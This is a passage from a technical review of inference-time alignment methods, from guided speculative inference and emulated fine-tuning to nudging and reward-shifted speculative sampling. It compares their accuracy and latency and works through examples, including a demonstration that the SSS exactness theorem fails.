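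With 16 candidates per step, GSI averaged 60.0% on five benchmarks for the Qwen2.5-Math pair, compared with 58.7% for RSD and 57.8% for soft best-of-n with the draft. The gaps were larger for Qwen3, where GSI averaged 66.9%, RSD 60.9% and the draft 58.5%. This version of RSD also generated 16 candidates per step and accepted 97% to 98% of the steps, so it behaved much like the draft alone.

Soft best-of-n with the target model was more accurate on average than GSI. The times per problem in the table are estimates, calculated by multiplying the reported time per step by the average number of steps.

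| Models | Candidates, n | GSI accuracy | GSI time | Target's accuracy | Target's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | 1 | 54.4% | 2.9 s | 58.2% | 3.6 s |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 4 | 59.5% | 4.6 s | 61.3% | 5.8 s |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 16 | 60.0% | 8.2 s | 62.1% | 9.9 s |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 64 | 60.7% | 21 s | 62.4% | 21 s |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 256 | 60.7% | 75 s | 62.5% | 65 s |
| Qwen3 | 1 | 61.5% | 8.4 s | 67.5% | 13.7 s |
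| Qwen3 | 4 | 65.2% | 15.0 s | 68.9% | 20.7 s |
| Qwen3 | 16 | 66.9% | 33.3 s | 69.4% | 45.1 s |
| Qwen3 | 64 | 67.0% | 93.9 s | 69.6% | 119.7 s |

The paper's headline latency reduction of up to 28% was measured on Qwen3 with four candidates. For Qwen2.5-Math, the reduction disappears at 64 candidates, and GSI is slower than the target at 256. With 256 candidates, soft best-of-n takes 5.46 seconds per step when the draft model generates them and 5.88 when the target does, so faster generation can save very little time. Both versions must score all 256 candidates with the same 7-billion-parameter reward model. Geuter and colleagues note that the reward model takes up a significant part of the running time and that a smaller one would probably increase GSI's advantage.

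Comparing only rows with equal n also favors GSI. With Qwen3, the target model reached 67.5% in 13.7 seconds when it generated one candidate per step, while GSI with four candidates reached 65.2% in 15.0 seconds. Generating one candidate per step is essentially ordinary generation, since there is nothing to choose between, and it needs neither a draft model nor a reward model. GSI did better with Qwen2.5-Math, where four candidates gave 59.5% in 4.6 seconds, between the target's results with one candidate and with four.

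### Starting with the target model

In *SPECS*, Cemri, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) propose a method that scores candidates in nearly the same way as GSI but starts with the target model writing the steps. In this notation, its score is r/β + log(π_target/π_draft), which is GSI's corrected reward divided by β. The draft takes over when at least one candidate step earns a high enough reward. An experiment motivated this order. The target wrote the first eight steps of a solution, and then either the target or the draft completed it. When the process reward after those eight steps was at least 0.5, the draft solved almost as many problems as the target, but below 0.5 the draft solved almost none. The target and the reward model can score the draft's candidates in parallel. Using a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, Cemri and colleagues report up to 18% lower latency than beam search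 with the target, at equal or higher accuracy. They also prove that the output approaches the tilted distribution as the number of candidates grows, assuming an ideal reward model that returns exactly the change in V at each step.

Geuter and colleagues compared GSI's accuracy with results from an earlier paper on SPECS. GSI scored 11.5 percentage points higher on MATH500 with four candidates, while SPECS scored 3.2 points higher on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, with 16 candidates. The two papers used different random subsets of questions, and each SPECS subset had only 100, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

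### Looking ahead with the draft model

*Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads* (Nakshatri et al., 2024) instead uses the draft model to look ahead. Like Transfer-Q, the method extends a partial answer before scoring it, but the draft writes the extensions, and the target and a reward function check them. Whether this requires a reward model depends on the constraint. The CommonGen benchmark asks for a sentence containing a given set of words, which a short program can check. No such program can check harmlessness, so the reward function would normally be a trained network. In both cases, the draft reduces the computation needed for the lookahead, but the method still needs a reward function.

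### Several draft models

GSI fails when its one draft model rarely writes the steps that the target favours. Rowan and Khisti (2026), in *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference*, address this by drawing candidates from several drafts. Each step that the target can write then needs to be possible for at least one of them. Let ψ be the average of the drafts' distributions, weighted by how many candidates each one writes. Under the weighting rule that they recommend, called the balance heuristic, the corrected reward becomes

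r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) + β log(π_target(y|x)/ψ(y|x))

The formula treats every candidate as a draw from ψ, whichever draft model generated it. Suppose a mathematics model and a coding model each generate half of the candidates, and a step has probability 0.000001 under the first and 0.01 under the second. Its probability under ψ is about 0.005. The mathematics model alone would almost never generate this step, and if it did, the ratio π_target/π_draft would give the step an extreme weight. Using ψ avoids both problems, but each draft model must also compute the probability of the candidates the others generated.

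Rowan and Khisti prove that the balance heuristic gives the smallest upper bound on the KL divergence when each draft model generates the same number of candidates. They point out that it may not give the smallest divergence.

The experiments used three draft models (the mathematics, general and coding versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion parameters each), a 7-billion-parameter target and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. With 48 candidates in total, the three drafts solved 52% of the MMLU-Pro questions and ordinary GSI solved 44%. With 192 candidates, the three drafts solved 44% and ordinary GSI solved 52%. Each of the two benchmarks had only 100 questions, so sampling error alone is about 5 percentage points and the results show no clear difference in accuracy. The time per step rose by 3% to 10%. The corrected reward was higher on MMLU-Pro, especially with few candidates, which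 suggests that the drafts complement one another outside mathematics. Using three drafts makes the proposals more robust, but it adds two models to memory and still requires the reward model.

### Models in memory and waits per step

The table shows how many models a server must keep loaded and how many stages must run in sequence for each reasoning step. Writing a complete step counts as one stage, and so does scoring a batch of candidates.

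| Method | Models in memory | Stages per step |
|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-n with the target | 2: target, reward model | 2 |
| RSD | 3: draft, target, reward model | 2, or 3 after a rejection |
| GSI, as Geuter and colleagues implemented it | 3: draft, target, reward model | 3, or 5 after a rejection |
| GSI with parallel scoring | 3: draft, target, reward model | 2, or 4 after a rejection |
| SPECS | 3: draft, target, reward model | 2 |
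| Speculative lookaheads | 2, or 3 if the reward function is a network | At least 2 per lookahead |
| GSI with three drafts and parallel scoring | 5: three drafts, target, reward model | 2, or 4 after a rejection |

GSI can be faster than soft best-of-n even though it has more stages, because the stages differ in length and the small draft model generates most of the text. Each of these methods still needs at least the target model and the reward model, unless a program can compute the reward. In the smaller GSI set-up, the reward model has 7 billion of the 15.5 billion weights, about 45%.

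### Why these methods judge correctness

Mathematics suits a process reward model because annotators can check its steps and because whether a step is correct doesn't depend on the user. One scorer can therefore serve everyone, and its training labels can come from known final answers.

A small draft model would also be a poor substitute for the scorer on hard problems. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to prefer correct solutions doesn't enable it to find them, but a larger model may recognise an error that the small one keeps making. The 5.5 example shows that the scorer can also fail, and that the target model's probabilities can then provide a useful second check.

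Style and safety are different because a preferred tone or a refusal often shows in the choice of words from the first tokens. A small model may be able to learn these word choices even if it can't solve difficult problems.

Liao and colleagues tested RSD on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama draft and an 8-billion-parameter target. They knew of no process reward model for general text, so they used a reward model trained on complete answers and applied it at each blank line. In comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo's answers, the draft won 7.1%, RSD 18.9% and the target alone 24.5%. RSD thus did worse than the target here, although in most of the reasoning tests it did no worse on average.

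The reward model was trained on complete answers but was used to score fragments, and Liao and colleagues did not tune the acceptance threshold extensively. The result therefore doesn't show that the approach must fail on general text. They expect a process reward model for general text and a better threshold to improve the result.

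## Small language models in place of the reward model

Preference training encodes the reward in a language model's probabilities. A developer who keeps a copy of the model from before training can recover the reward by dividing the trained model's probabilities by the original's. Both models give a probability for every token, so this method works on unfinished answers and on general instructions, for which Liao and colleagues knew of no process reward model. Both models can also be much smaller than the target model.

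### Recovering the reward from two models

Suppose a developer trains a small model on human preferences, and the training reaches the optimum of the reward objective with its KL penalty. Call the model before training the reference draft and the model after training the aligned draft. The aligned draft is then the tilted version of the reference draft:

π_aligned(y|x) = π_reference(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

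Here Z(x) is a sum over the reference draft's answers. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_aligned(y|x)/π_reference(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The log-ratio term is the implicit reward. It differs from r only by β log Z(x), which depends on the prompt and not on the answer, so the difference changes neither the predicted preferences nor the tilted distribution. In the earlier example, three answers had probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the log-ratios between the tilted and original probabilities are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Each is 1.03 below the true reward, so the gaps between them match the gaps between the true rewards.

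DPO relies on the same identity. It puts the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of r and adjusts the language model's weights directly:

−log σ(β log(π_aligned(y_w|x)/π_reference(y_w|x)) − β log(π_aligned(y_l|x)/π_reference(y_l|x)))

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) describes a DPO model as a by-product of training a reward model. Anyone who has both the DPO model and its starting checkpoint already has a reward model.

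The identity also covers models trained in other ways. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) notes that any fine-tuned model is optimal for the reward defined by its own log-ratio. This is true by construction, as it was for REAR, so it doesn't show that the reward matches what people want. If the small model learned the preferences badly, its log-ratio will be a bad reward.

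### Emulated fine-tuning

The tilt factor exp(r/β) equals the ratio of the two small models' probabilities, apart from the constant. Emulated fine-tuning uses this ratio to tilt the target model:

π(y|x) ∝ π_target(y|x) · π_aligned(y|x)/π_reference(y|x)

The formula has no β because the small model's training has already fixed the strength of the tilt. Rescaling over all possible answers is still impossible, so Mitchell and colleagues apply the rule to one token at a time and rescale after each:

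π(y_t|x, y_<t) ∝ π_target(y_t|x, y_<t) · π_aligned(y_t|x, y_<t)/π_reference(y_t|x, y_<t)

They illustrate the method with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The correct answer is Paris, but an untuned model may give his year of birth because it has not learned to answer the question asked. The table uses invented probabilities.

| Next token | Target | Reference draft | Aligned draft | Ratio of drafts | Product | Rescaled |
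|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Boston | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 1955 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.14 |

The aligned draft assigns higher probability to cities than to years but can't identify the correct city. The ratio of its probability to the reference draft's is the same for both cities, so applying it lowers the probability of the year without changing the target's relative probabilities for the cities. Dividing by the reference draft's probability removes whatever the two small models have in common, including gaps in their knowledge.

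Mitchell and colleagues tested combining a small tuned model with a large untuned one in the Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon families. The small models had 7 billion parameters and the large ones 65 to 180 billion. They used GPT-4 to judge answers to 256 conversational prompts and 256 questions from a Reddit forum. On average, the combination closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small tuned model and the large tuned one. Helpfulness improved less and depended more on the size of the fine-tuned model.

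GPT-4 is an imperfect judge of facts. On 100 answers, it agreed with human annotators 61% of the time about whether an answer contained an error. The researchers checked 30 of the disagreements carefully and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

A developer can also mix several implicit rewards. Mitchell and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then weighted their log-ratios by λ and 1 − λ. Changing λ moved the answers smoothly between the two goals without retraining. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter target with a 70-billion-parameter one gave a better trade-off.

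### Drafting with the aligned model

Emulated fine-tuning runs all three models for each token. With Llama-2-70B as the target and a 7-billion-parameter pair, it generated 6.1 tokens per second on the Reddit questions, while a 70-billion-parameter model alone generated 9.3. The small models slow generation out of proportion to their size. Together they have a fifth as many weights as the target, but a 7-billion-parameter model alone generated only 28 tokens per second, so each of its passes took about a third as long as a pass of the large model.

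Speculative sampling can recover this time. The product in the formula can be regrouped as π_aligned · (π_target/π_reference), which is the aligned draft's distribution corrected for the difference between a large and a small untuned model. Mitchell and colleagues found that this correction is small for most tokens and very large for a few. The aligned draft can therefore write the text and let the other two models check it:

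1. The aligned draft writes a block of tokens.
2. The target and the reference draft each read the block in a single pass.
3. The system computes the emulated fine-tuning distribution at every position and draws a token from each, with a random seed fixed by the position.
4. It keeps the drafted tokens up to the first disagreement and starts a new block from there. If the very first token disagrees, it uses the token it drew instead.

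The output is identical to that of ordinary emulated fine-tuning. The table shows speeds with Llama-2-7B-chat as the aligned draft and Llama-2-70B-base as the target.

| Tokens per block | Conversational prompts | Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|
| No drafting | 6.0 tokens/s | 6.1 tokens/s |
| 2 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 13.2 |
| 8 | 13.8 | 15.1 |
| 16 | 12.1 | 14.2 |

The best result, 15.1 tokens per second, is nearly 2.5 times as fast as emulated fine-tuning without drafting, but only 1.6 times as fast as the 70-billion-parameter model alone. The aligned draft both proposes the tokens and supplies one of the reward's two terms. The system doesn't need a conventional reward model, but it still has to store and run the reference draft.

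### Proxy-tuning

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) applies the same rule to logits, the raw scores that a language model converts into probabilities. It adds the difference between the small models' logits to the target's logits, which has the same effect as multiplying the target's probabilities by the ratio of the small models' probabilities. The experiments used Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-7B to steer larger untuned Llama-2 models. The combination beat Llama-2-7B-chat in every test except one for toxic text, where it was 0.1% behind. The paper also shows how to steer GPT-3.5 through an interface that returns only the five highest logits.

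The small models don't have to come from the target model's family. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) converts each model's predictions from tokens into bytes, which all the models share. It steered Llama-3.1-8B with a tuned and an untuned OLMo2 model of 1 billion parameters each, and the steered model consistently outperformed both the untuned Llama model and the small tuned model.

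### Searching with the log-ratio

In 2024, Zhou, Liu and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, used the implicit reward to choose between pieces of text written by the target, leaving the target's token probabilities alone. The search works as follows:

1. The system keeps W unfinished answers.
2. The target writes K different continuations of each, L tokens long.
3. The two small models read all WK results, and the system scores each by log(π_aligned/π_reference) over the whole answer so far.
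4. The system keeps the W highest-scoring results and repeats until the answers are complete, then returns the best one.

When W = 1 and each chunk is long enough to hold a complete answer, the method is best-of-N with the log-ratio as the reward. The small models need only the generated text, so the method also works on a target that returns no probabilities.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, Zhou and colleagues used Zephyr-7B-beta and the model it was trained from as the pair of small models. Scores are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for answer length.

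| Target | Alone | With weak-to-strong search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 16.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 27.2% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4% | 37.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 16.0% | 20.1% |

The small models won only about 10% of comparisons when they wrote the answers themselves. They could still improve a target model that won 34%, because ranking two pieces of text is easier than writing a good one.

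However, the target generates many extra tokens. In experiments on film reviews and summaries, Zhou and colleagues used W = K = 4 and L = 5, so the target generated 16 tokens for each token in the final answer. Two GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters each scored the candidates. Because these models are so small, almost all of the computation goes into generating candidates.

### Where token-by-token transfer fails

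If training reaches the optimum, the log-ratio of an unfinished answer is the value function minus a constant:

β log(π_aligned(y_≤t|x)/π_reference(y_≤t|x)) = V_draft(x, y_≤t) − β log Z(x)

The exact rule for the next token needs a value function that averages over completions written by the target. V_draft can score fragments, but it averages over completions written by the reference draft, and the two models may finish the same opening very differently.

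In the earlier two-token example, the target starts with A or B with probability 0.5 each. It reaches a rewarded ending with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B, and the tilt factor for rewarded endings is 3. Suppose a small model reaches a rewarded ending with probability 0.5 after either token. Because A and B lead to rewarded endings equally often in the small model, even perfect preference training leaves the probability of each first token at 0.5. Training does raise the probability of a rewarded ending after either token, from 0.5 to 0.75. The ratio of the aligned draft's probabilities to the reference draft's is therefore 1 for both first tokens, 1.5 for a rewarded ending and 0.5 for any other ending.

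Emulated fine-tuning multiplies the target's probabilities by these ratios:

| First token | Rewarded ending | Other ending | Sum | Chance of a rewarded ending after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 1.40 | 0.96 |
| B | 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

The system still starts with A 50% of the time instead of 70%, so it reaches a rewarded ending with probability 0.61, the same as the earlier system that waited for the reward. The target alone reaches one with probability 0.5 and the optimum is 0.75, so the system achieves less than half of the possible improvement.

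The error comes from rescaling after each token, which discards the sums 1.40 and 0.60. Multiplying the first-token probabilities by those sums would have given 0.5 × 1.40 = 0.7 for A and 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.3 for B. The pair's reward does not cause the error, because over a complete answer the ratio is three times as high for rewarded endings as for others, as it should be. Tilting complete answers by that ratio would produce the optimum.

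Transfer can even do harm. Suppose the small model reaches a rewarded ending with probability 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B, the reverse of the target's probabilities. Training then lowers its probability of starting with A to 0.3, and emulated fine-tuning applies this change to the target. The endings are still tilted correctly, but the overall chance of a rewarded ending falls to 0.46, lower than with the unmodified target.

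The error disappears if the small and large models are equally likely to finish each opening well. This is plausible for preferences about tone or refusals, which often depend on the first few words. It is less plausible for a difficult proof, because the large model may be able to complete an approach that the small model can't. Weak-to-strong search is less prone to this error because it scores longer chunks. In the example, one-token chunks would leave A and B tied, but a two-token chunk would include the ending, so its score would separate good answers from bad ones.

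Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026) make the same substitution in image generation. Their *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* transfers implicit rewards between flow models, which turn random noise into an image over many steps. At each step, the method takes a large frozen model's prediction and adds the difference between the predictions of a small tuned model and a small untuned one. They prove that this tilts each individual step exactly, but acknowledge that it uses the small pair's value function in place of the large model's, which they consider valid only for images that both models could plausibly produce.

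A 2.5-billion-parameter pair raised an 8-billion-parameter target's score on GenEval from 0.68 to 0.90. GenEval tests whether images contain the requested objects in the right arrangement. The small tuned model scored 0.93 alone, so the large model added nothing on this measure. However, the combination beat the small tuned model on a measure of human preference. Too strong a tilt produced garish colours and plain white backgrounds, a visual form of reward over-optimisation.

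### Applying the ratio to the trained model itself

Alignment-Aware Decoding avoids the mismatch by comparing a single model before and after DPO, with no separate target. At each position, it keeps the tokens whose probability under the DPO model is at least a tenth of the highest token probability. From these it chooses the one with the highest ratio π_DPO/π_SFT, where π_SFT is the model before DPO. If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.02 under the DPO model and 0.5, 0.15 and 0.002 before it, their ratios are 1, 2 and 10. The filter removes the third token, so the method chooses the second. Without the filter, tiny probabilities can produce huge ratios, and the text typically degenerates.

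Berdoz and colleagues designed the method because answers that were likely before training tend to stay likely in a tilted model. Suppose one answer has a reward 1 higher than another, but the model was ten times less likely to write it before training. At β = 1, the tilt multiplies its relative probability by only 2.7, so the better answer remains 3.7 times less likely than the worse one. Choosing by the ratio ignores the original probabilities, except where the filter uses them.

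In a study with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 40 human raters preferred Alignment-Aware Decoding to always taking the DPO model's most probable token in 58.7% of comparisons, and to a version of emulated fine-tuning in 70.8%. But with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on one of the datasets, a GPT-4 judge chose the method's output over the DPO model's ordinary output only 44% of the time. Results were mixed for models trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, instead of DPO.

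The generating model has been through preference training, so this is not a way to align a frozen target. The results still matter for the small pairs because they suggest that the log-ratio contains useful information that ordinary sampling from the trained model does not use.

### Nudging

A small aligned model can also write part of the answer itself, without a reference draft or a ratio. This requires one fewer model, but nothing cancels the small model's mistakes. In the Yo-Yo Ma example, the aligned draft would write "Boston" as often as "Paris".

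Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, presented at the ACL conference in 2025, limit this risk by using the small model only where the target is unsure:

1. The untuned target writes tokens as long as its most probable next token has a probability above a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4.
2. When the probability falls below the threshold, the small aligned model writes one word.
3. The target continues from the extended text.

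Two observations support this design. Fei and colleagues compared large models before and after alignment and found that the most likely token had a probability below 0.5 at fewer than about 11% of positions, yet these included over 80% of the positions where alignment substantially changed the choice of token. At such positions, the large aligned model's first choice was usually among the small aligned model's top three for Llama-2 and Gemma-2, though less often for OLMo. Most of the inserted words are openings, list numbers and transitions, such as "Great" or "So".

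The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. The large and small models have 70 billion and 7 billion parameters for Llama-2, 27 billion and 2 billion for Gemma-2, and 7 billion and 1 billion for OLMo.

| Family | Large untuned | Small aligned | Large aligned | Nudging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 33.8 | 42.5 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| Gemma-2 | 12.4 | 55.7 | 74.4 | 70.3 |
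| OLMo | 28.9 | 31.3 | 39.2 | 40.8 |

The small model supplied only about 10% of the tokens. With caching, nudging Llama-2-70B with Llama-2-7B-chat ran at 0.87 times the speed of the large model alone. Fei and colleagues also report that proxy-tuning took 18.6 times as long as nudging, but they ran both through an interface without caching, which puts proxy-tuning at a disadvantage because it calls three models at every token. Mitchell and colleagues found that the same three-model rule took only about 1.5 times as long as the target model alone.

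The benchmark gains probably overstate how much the small model contributes to reasoning. Untuned Gemma-2-27B solved 6.7% of the GSM8K mathematics problems in this test, where the prompt contained only an instruction, but 82.6% in a different study, described below, where the prompt also contained four worked examples. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from getting the target model to answer in the expected form. Fei and colleagues use "alignment" mainly to mean following instructions, and they say they have not thoroughly tested conflicts between human values.

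### Weak-to-strong decoding

Song, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Well Begun is Half Done*, have the small model write the opening of the answer and the target model finish it. They found that untuned models rarely produce a well-aligned opening, but can continue one much more easily after the first tokens. Their draft model, Pilot-3B, is a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that they trained with DPO on preferences about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

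The target computes the probability it would have given each token of the draft's text. The system switches to the target once the geometric mean of these probabilities over six consecutive tokens reaches 0.8. Averaging keeps a single predictable word from triggering the switch, and one unlikely token can delay it. Five tokens at 0.95 and one at 0.3 have a geometric mean of 0.78, so the draft continues. The draft writes at most 512 tokens by default.

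With Llama-3.1-70B as the target, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 2.5% to 23.7%. Best-of-N with an external reward model reached 5.7%, and ARGS reached 3.5%. Accuracy on GSM8K hardly changed, from 82.3% to 82.5%, although training had made the draft worse at mathematics. On these problems, the switch to the target came early, and the target generated most of each answer.

On general instructions, the improvement may come more from the draft model than from the collaboration. Song and colleagues found that the AlpacaEval score rose dramatically when they raised the threshold or lengthened the window, both of which make the draft model write more of the answer. The draft model also has no control after the switch, so it can't correct a target model that begins well and later goes wrong. Nudging can intervene at any point, if the target model is uncertain when it makes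 the mistake.

### Pairs of models that got worse

Nudging relies on the small model to provide good guidance whenever the target model is uncertain. *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) tested this assumption with nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and safety. The results depended heavily on the pair of models. On 100 GSM8K problems, guidance from a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model raised the accuracy of untuned Llama-3.1-8B from 11% to 59%. On 100 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, guidance from the same Gemma model lowered the target's accuracy from 58% to 45%, and guidance from small Qwen and Llama models lowered it to 48% and 51%, respectively. When a small Qwen model guided a larger one, performance fell on all six benchmarks.

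Results tended to be poor where the small model intervened often, especially when it supplied more than about 20% of the tokens. The correlation was statistically significant on three of the six benchmarks. Gan and colleagues attribute it to compounding errors. A bad token from the small model raises the target model's uncertainty about how to continue, which triggers further interventions.

Limiting the number of interventions doesn't solve the problem. When Gan and colleagues capped guidance at 15% of tokens, accuracy on GSM8K fell for all four pairs tested, in one case from 67% to 58%. The cap removes good suggestions along with bad ones, so frequent intervention seems to result from poor guidance rather than cause it.

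Their own method, BlendIn, averages the two models' distributions when the target is unsure:

P_blend = α P_small + (1 − α) P_target

The weight α rises with the small model's confidence relative to the target's. If the small model's highest probability is 0.6 and the target's is 0.3, α is at least 0.67. The system raises α by up to 0.1 when the target also gives some probability to the small model's first choice, then picks the most probable token in the blend.

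The reported improvement of up to 50% over Nudging is a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 on 100 prompts from the safety benchmark XSTest, a difference of five prompts. On the full test sets, BlendIn gained at most 0.02 over Nudging, well within the margin of error. The XSTest results are hard to interpret because the pair of models that scored 0.10 with Nudging on the sample scored 0.90 on the full set, a gap far too large to come from sampling. With the Gemma guide on TruthfulQA, BlendIn raised accuracy from 45% to 50%, still below the 58% that Llama-3.1-8B achieved without guidance. Gan and colleagues suggest measuring the intervention rate on a small sample as an early warning, but say developers must still test each pair before using it.

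## Reward-shifted speculative sampling

Mitchell and colleagues added drafting to an alignment method to make it faster. Li and colleagues instead changed the acceptance rule of speculative sampling so that a preference-trained draft model could influence the output. They call this reward-shifted speculative sampling (SSS) and presented it in November 2025 at EMNLP, a natural language processing conference. Their paper includes a theorem stating that SSS samples exactly from the tilted distribution. If the theorem held, a small draft model could replace the external reward model, and the only error would come from the draft's imperfect learning of the preference.

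### Why the standard check removes the preference

The standard speculative sampling rule rejects and replaces draft tokens so that the output follows the target model's distribution. Training the draft model on human preferences, the simplest way to combine the two ideas, therefore doesn't align the output. It also slows generation, because the draft's predictions differ more from the target's and the rule rejects more of its tokens.

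Li and colleagues measured the drop in acceptance with two pairs of models from Meta's 2022 OPT family. The last two columns show the results of Leviathan and colleagues' formula for blocks of K = 4 tokens.

| Target | Draft | Acceptance before alignment | Acceptance after | Tokens per target pass before | Tokens per target pass after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | OPT-125M | 0.33 | 0.08 | 1.49 | 1.09 |
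| OPT-13B | OPT-350M | 0.42 | 0.13 | 1.70 | 1.15 |

At 1.09 tokens per target pass, drafting saves time only if a draft pass takes less than about 2% as long as a target pass, compared with 12% before alignment. *Efficiently Aligning Draft Models via Parameter- and Data-Efficient Adaptation* (2026) describes the reverse problem, in which a developer fine-tunes the target and the old draft no longer matches it.

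### The acceptance rule in SSS

SSS compares the target with the reference draft instead of the aligned draft:

1. The aligned draft writes K tokens.
2. The target and the reference draft each read those tokens in a single pass.
3. The system goes through the tokens from left to right and accepts each with probability min(1, π_target/π_reference).
4. At the first rejection, it discards that token and the rest of the block. It draws a replacement from the positive part of π_aligned · (π_target/π_reference − 1), rescaled to sum to one.
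5. If all K tokens pass, the system starts the next block. It doesn't draw an extra token from the target, as standard speculative sampling does, because the target's distribution is no longer the goal.

Suppose a token has probability 0.1 under both the target and the reference draft, and preference training has raised its probability to 0.4 in the aligned draft. The standard rule accepts the token a quarter of the time, which returns its probability to 0.1. SSS always accepts it, so the token keeps its higher probability. The ratio π_target/π_reference corrects only for the difference between a large and a small model before preference training, much as GSI's log-ratio does for whole reasoning steps.

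The acceptance rate should therefore recover most of what it lost when the draft was aligned. In standard speculative sampling with the reference draft, the rate is the average of min(1, π_target/π_reference) over the tokens that the reference draft proposes. SSS averages the same quantity over the aligned draft's proposals. Preference training can still lower the rate by steering the draft towards tokens that are less likely under the target than under the reference draft, but raising a token's probability in the draft no longer reduces that token's chance of acceptance.

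Li and colleagues describe the target's role as keeping the text fluent, but the acceptance check only compares a token's probability under the target with its probability under the reference draft. If a token has probability 0.001 under the target and 0.0005 under the reference draft, SSS accepts it every time the aligned draft proposes it. This holds even if preference training has mistakenly raised the token's probability to 0.2 in the aligned draft, so the token's low probability under the target does not prevent the error.

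The paper's algorithm lists two models as inputs, the target and the aligned draft, but SSS needs three checkpoints because both formulas also use the reference draft's probabilities. The reference draft is the small model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred answers in the dataset, and the aligned draft is a copy of it trained further with DPO. The effects of SFT are present in both drafts and largely cancel in the ratio of their probabilities, so the target receives mostly what DPO added.

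### Testing the theorem on three tokens

According to Theorem 1, SSS generates every answer with its probability under π* if preference training reached its optimum, so that the aligned draft is the tilted version of the reference draft. A three-token vocabulary is enough to test this. Suppose the reward doubles the weight of "green" and leaves the other two tokens unchanged.

| Token | Reference draft | Tilt factor | Aligned draft | Target | π_target/π_reference |
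|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.5 | 1 | 0.385 | 0.6 | 1.20 |
| green | 0.3 | 2 | 0.462 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| blue | 0.2 | 1 | 0.154 | 0.3 | 1.50 |

SSS always accepts red and blue when the aligned draft proposes them, but accepts green only a third of the time. The draft proposes green with probability 0.462, so the probability of a rejection is 0.462 × 2/3 = 0.308. The positive part of the replacement formula is 0.077 for both red and blue, so after rescaling, each is chosen as the replacement half of the time.

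| Token | Drafted and accepted | Added by replacement | SSS output | Tilted optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.385 | 0.154 | 0.538 | 0.545 |
| green | 0.154 | 0 | 0.154 | 0.182 |
| blue | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.308 | 0.273 |

The aligned draft is perfect in this example, but the output still differs from the optimum. SSS raises the probability of green from 0.1 to 0.154, about two thirds of the intended increase to 0.182.

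The error enters where the proof replaces π_target/π_reference with π*/π_aligned. The two are equal if each tilted distribution is just the original multiplied by exp(r/β), with no rescaling. But the products for the reference draft add up to 1.3 in the example and those for the target to 1.1, and a later line of the proof requires π* to sum to one. A system can also only sample from a draft whose probabilities sum to one. With proper distributions, the relation is

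π*/π_aligned = (π_target/π_reference)/Z_t, where Z_t = Σ π_aligned · π_target/π_reference

and the sum runs over the vocabulary at position t. In the example, Z_t is 0.462 + 0.154 + 0.231 = 0.846, or 1.1/1.3. SSS matches the optimum at this position only if Z_t = 1.

Changing the zero point of the reward doesn't help. Subtracting a constant from the reward can make the products sum to one for either the reference draft or the target, but not for both unless the two sums were already equal.

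Preference training changes each token's probability in the small model by some factor, and Z_t is the average of that factor over the target's next-token distribution. The average over the reference draft's distribution is always 1, because the increases and decreases in probability must balance. The theorem holds only if Z_t is also 1. This is true if the target and the reference draft are the same model, but then the aligned draft alone would be enough.

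### How large the error can be

The gap in the example is small because the tilt is mild. It can be larger under a stronger tilt because the acceptance rule caps the probability of some tokens. If the target assigns a token a lower probability than the reference draft does, the token's replacement weight is zero, so it can enter the text only as an accepted draft. Its final probability is then π_aligned · π_target/π_reference, which can't exceed π_target/π_reference however large the reward.

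On a dangerous request, the reference draft might begin a refusal with probability 0.1 and the target with probability 0.01. If the tilt factor is 1,000 for refusing and 1 for the other tokens, the aligned draft refuses 99% of the time and the tilted optimum for the target refuses 91% of the time. SSS refuses only 9.9% of the time, because it rejects nine out of ten of the draft's refusals and replaces each with something else. Such a gap between the reference draft and the target is plausible, because fine-tuning on preferred answers may well have taught the reference draft to refuse more readily than an untuned target.

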